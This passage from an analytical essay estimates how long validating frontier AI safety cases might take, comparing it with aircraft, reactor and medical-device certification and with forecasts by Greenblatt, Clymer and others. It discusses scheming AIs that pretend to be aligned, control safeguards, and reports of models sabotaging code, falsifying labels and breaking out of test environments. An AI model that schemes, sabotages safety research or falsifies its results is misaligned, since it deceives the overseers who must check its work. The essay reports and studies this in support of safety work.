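Even infinitely fast AI would leave 4.5 months of human work and four months of trials. Without AI, twice as many reviewers would shorten the 22 months to 16 at best, because they would not speed up the trials or the fixes.

The last row is the hardest to improve. If the task takes a year, or if its harm takes a year to appear, each round of trials takes a year too. Researchers might find a shorter test that predicts the result of the long one, but they would first have to show that its predictions hold. Heart valves have such a test, in which machines wear the valves out quickly to predict how they will last.

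People probably can't hand over all the reviewing to AI either, because someone has to decide whether to go ahead. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI can now write a coherent one that nobody understands. They suggest asking decision-makers to defend the case without AI help, or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. They have not yet tried these tests on anyone, so it is unclear how long a person would need to prepare.

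The estimate depends more on the number of faults than on any other assumption about labour, and nobody knows what that number would be. With three faults and AI help, validation would take ten months, nearly all of a one-year lead. Yudkowsky's minimum of 50% or two years covers building the system as well as checking it, so this estimate can't confirm or refute his figure.

The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the developer already knows how to test the model and that the trials resemble the real task. The committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard has spent seven years on methods for much simpler systems. The trials would also show very little about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Ryan Greenblatt considers this the hardest problem.

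### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In January 2025 he estimated that if a company built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work done on a computer, it would have a less than 20% chance of successfully making a high-assurance safety case.

By this he means a thorough, auditable argument that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests a limit of 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime, including the risk from stolen models. He guesses that most people would find this risk roughly acceptable if nothing outside the company forced it to hurry. If AI could save lives, delaying it also leads to deaths, and he notes that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. He has some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

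The company would have to protect its models from the most determined hacking by the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this within four years, especially without badly slowing its own work.

It would also have to deal with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to be aligned. Greenblatt thinks that scheming is reasonably likely and that current tests can't rule it out. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate to about 3%, but he gave that only about a 15% chance.

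Even then, the company would need evidence strong enough to reduce the risk about thirteenfold by Greenblatt's count, though dividing 3% by the 0.25% limit gives twelve. One source of such evidence is control, meaning safeguards that should prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control couldn't achieve a tenfold reduction at a price a competitive company could pay. Even a tenfold reduction would leave the risk at 0.3%, slightly over the limit.

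These figures are judgements, and the conclusion depends heavily on the risk limit. A company that accepted a 5% risk could tolerate a 3% chance of scheming without any control, but it would still have to protect its models from theft.

Doubts about each part of a safety case also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of that piece have to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole piece requires 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, 99.75% confidence would require about 99.96% in each. A failed argument doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is dangerous, and separate arguments for the same claim can make up for each other's weaknesses, but a complete safety case would have far more than seven parts.

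Greenblatt then asked whether AI could do enough of the safety work in time. In his optimistic scenario, AIs make research labour three times as productive for one year and ten times as productive for another, which adds up to 13 years' worth of work. He assumed that half of this would be lost to delays in putting the AIs to use, to safety precautions and to work that AI can't easily speed up, leaving about six extra years.

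However, about five of the six years come from the more productive AIs, which might be scheming. A scheming AI could sabotage the safety research or falsify its results, so the company would need a safety case for these AIs before using them to help write the next safety case. Greenblatt doubted that they would be even four times less likely to scheme than their successors. In 2026, Anthropic found models sabotaging code and falsifying labels, which makes the concern look more realistic.

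This limit is more serious than the one in the illustrative estimate, where AI help was only incomplete. If the developer can't trust the AI's work, people have to check it, and most of the tenfold speed-up may disappear. AI would still speed up work whose results people can check quickly, such as a computer-checked proof.

Greenblatt didn't expect a company to wait until it had a convincing safety case. He expected the necessary pause to last many years and ruin the company's competitive position unless an agreement or regulation slowed its rivals. He also thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its own AI to reduce the risk from less careful rivals.

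Nearly two of his four years have passed, and METR thought Anthropic's August risk report fell well short of ruling out misalignment. That is consistent with his forecast, although Anthropic was not trying to meet his limit and the models were less capable than those he had in mind.

### Estimates since January 2025

In February 2026, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that people would need at least a few months to work out how to safely hand over safety work to AI. If the handover started well, he thought the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over rivals.

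These figures are consistent with his earlier pessimism, because the 90% applies only if the first AIs are already trustworthy, and the post mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately. He still thought it unlikely that developers would have to make safety cases before going further.

The post also explains why a faster AI may save little calendar time. Suppose people need four months to understand and check the work, and the rest would take 20 months at human speed. An AI that works 20 times faster finishes its part in one month, so the total is five months. One that works 500 times faster finishes in little more than a day, but the total is still just over four months. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the part of a task nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole task can be done.

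Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, is more optimistic. He thinks it is possible to be more than 90% confident that a superintelligent AI is safe, and perhaps more than 95% if developers have a couple of years for careful research. He argues that developers can test an AI on tasks they can judge, then trust it with similar ones, including building and checking a somewhat better AI, which then builds and checks the next.

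If each of ten handovers in such a chain had a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one did would be about 5%. That would match Clymer's 95%, but it is 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer doesn't expect companies to provide high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years. Much of the apparent disagreement about time is therefore about how much confidence is enough.

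Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects solving alignment to take longer than a rushed company would have. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he said that alignment was probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. He and his co-authors propose pausing once AI outperforms top experts, until the problem is solved. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that one co-author, Thomas Larsen, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

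These estimates are mostly inside views, which tend to be too optimistic. This is the best reason to consider certification times, even if they are a poor match for AI validation.

### Are the certification times too short or too long?

One view is that AI validation will take at least as long as certifying aircraft, reactors or medical devices, because developers have less information to work from. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, don't estimate how long validation will take, but they give good reasons to expect difficulty. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the model changes.

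The 777-9 supports this view. Boeing had decades of experience and started from an approved design, yet the aircraft is still uncertified after almost 13 years. If a familiar product can take that long, a few months sounds optimistic for an unfamiliar one like an AI system.

Having less prior knowledge about a technology doesn't always make validation take longer, because a developer can sometimes collect new evidence quickly. IDx-DR, a device that relies on machine learning, went from its main trial to authorisation in at most 16 months because specialists could tell immediately whether each answer was right.

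It may also mean that no amount of time is enough. More years of the same checks might not help an AI developer who has no test for scheming, just as they might not have helped Boeing with MCAS. A longer validation period would be useful only if researchers used it to invent better tests, and we can learn very little from certification times about how long that takes.

The opposite view is that certification times greatly overestimate how long AI validation would take, because regulators spend much of that time on procedure. NuScale's certification supports this. Acceptance and rulemaking took 31 of its 72 months, and a company deciding whether to use its own model needs neither. Kemmerer's review also finished nine months early, though critics dispute whether the staff left out important work.

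But without those steps, NuScale's total is still 41 months. Procedure can also be useful, as Congress's new requirements were in the case of the MAX 7. The ASR hip, which reached American patients through the quick 510(k) route, is a stronger warning against skipping steps.

It would be reasonable to exclude steps that only settle a product's legal status and count those that make someone look for faults. The illustrative estimate does this by leaving out rulemaking and public comment. Its review times may still be too short, because they include no time for people to argue about what the evidence means.

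### Can AI developers borrow the methods instead?

Most writers on AI safety cases are more interested in the methods than in the number of years, and they hope these methods will work for AI too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries that already use them, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

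Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, agree that the methods can transfer, but think AI researchers have borrowed little more than the basic idea. In traditional industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and update it until they retire the product. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record the risk that remains. The three argue that AI developers usually produce a safety case shortly before release, and report in it that they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it.

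Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in that process. If AI developers don't also make safety decisions throughout development, the use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

Their alternative could apply, for example, to a developer that worries its model could help someone make a biological weapon but can't remove every relevant fact from an enormous training set. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds another safeguard for requests that get through. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer documents each decision.

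The method becomes less clear when the possible harm is human extinction. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues concede that the severity of extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny probability would give an infinite risk. They turn to a British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when going further would cost grossly more than it was worth. This leaves the developer to judge how much risk to accept. Greenblatt's 0.25% is also a judgement, but an outsider can check a safety case against it.

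Greenblatt worries instead that asking researchers to write a safety case encourages them to argue that a model is safe rather than collect evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already know this problem as "paper safety", in which people write documents merely to approve a decision already made. They think a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

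This answers his concern about method well, but not his prediction that companies will go ahead without a convincing case. Starting early isn't enough either, as Boeing showed when it underrated the danger of MCAS.

OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents during training goes partway towards what Feakins and colleagues want. Starting earlier could also shorten the wait between training and use, because some of the checking would happen during training, though the total effort might rise.

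Lee and colleagues would change the method further. They expect developers to keep discovering new abilities and new ways of failing, so they offer templates for safety cases that change as the evidence does. When nobody knows the right answers, they also suggest comparing an AI with the people or software it would replace. That works for one of their examples, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, but an action nobody has taken before has no such baseline.

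The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is some of the best evidence that the methods transfer. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The reviewers looked for counterexamples, as they would with any safety case, and found two:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.
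- In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

Neither case required stealth. The software had access to an important system, and the usual checks failed. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind's argument covered only the model or also the tools connected to it, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. These are ordinary questions in safety engineering. Asking them exposed gaps in an argument about frontier AI, but closing those gaps would be harder than finding them.

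AI developers could also borrow a method from the Boeing 777, whose test programme targeted known faults. They could build tests from past incidents, such as models breaking out of test environments. But the most worrying AI failures may be ones that weaker models could not have caused, so tests based on past incidents could miss them.

Some people doubt that even the certification methods transfer to AI. Their clearest examples are DO-178C's coverage tests, which mean little for a neural network, and methods designed for random failures, which work badly against an adversary.

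The runway sign classifier reached Level C, which counts against a complete rejection, although it does only one narrow task. A review cited by Christensen and colleagues found that no single method was sufficient for every level of criticality, which suggests using several together.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that aviation's strictest target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is a target for the safety argument, not a rate engineers have measured. AI developers therefore can't dismiss the aviation approach just because they can't measure such low rates either.

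Barrett and colleagues tried their approach to understanding on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on an AI coding agent at an imaginary robotics company. They could apply it to both, but the type of evidence changed. A safety case can rely on measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rely on theory about systems that nobody has built when uncertainty is very high. A decision-maker can still use the method to list what nobody understands, and may conclude that the action should not go ahead.
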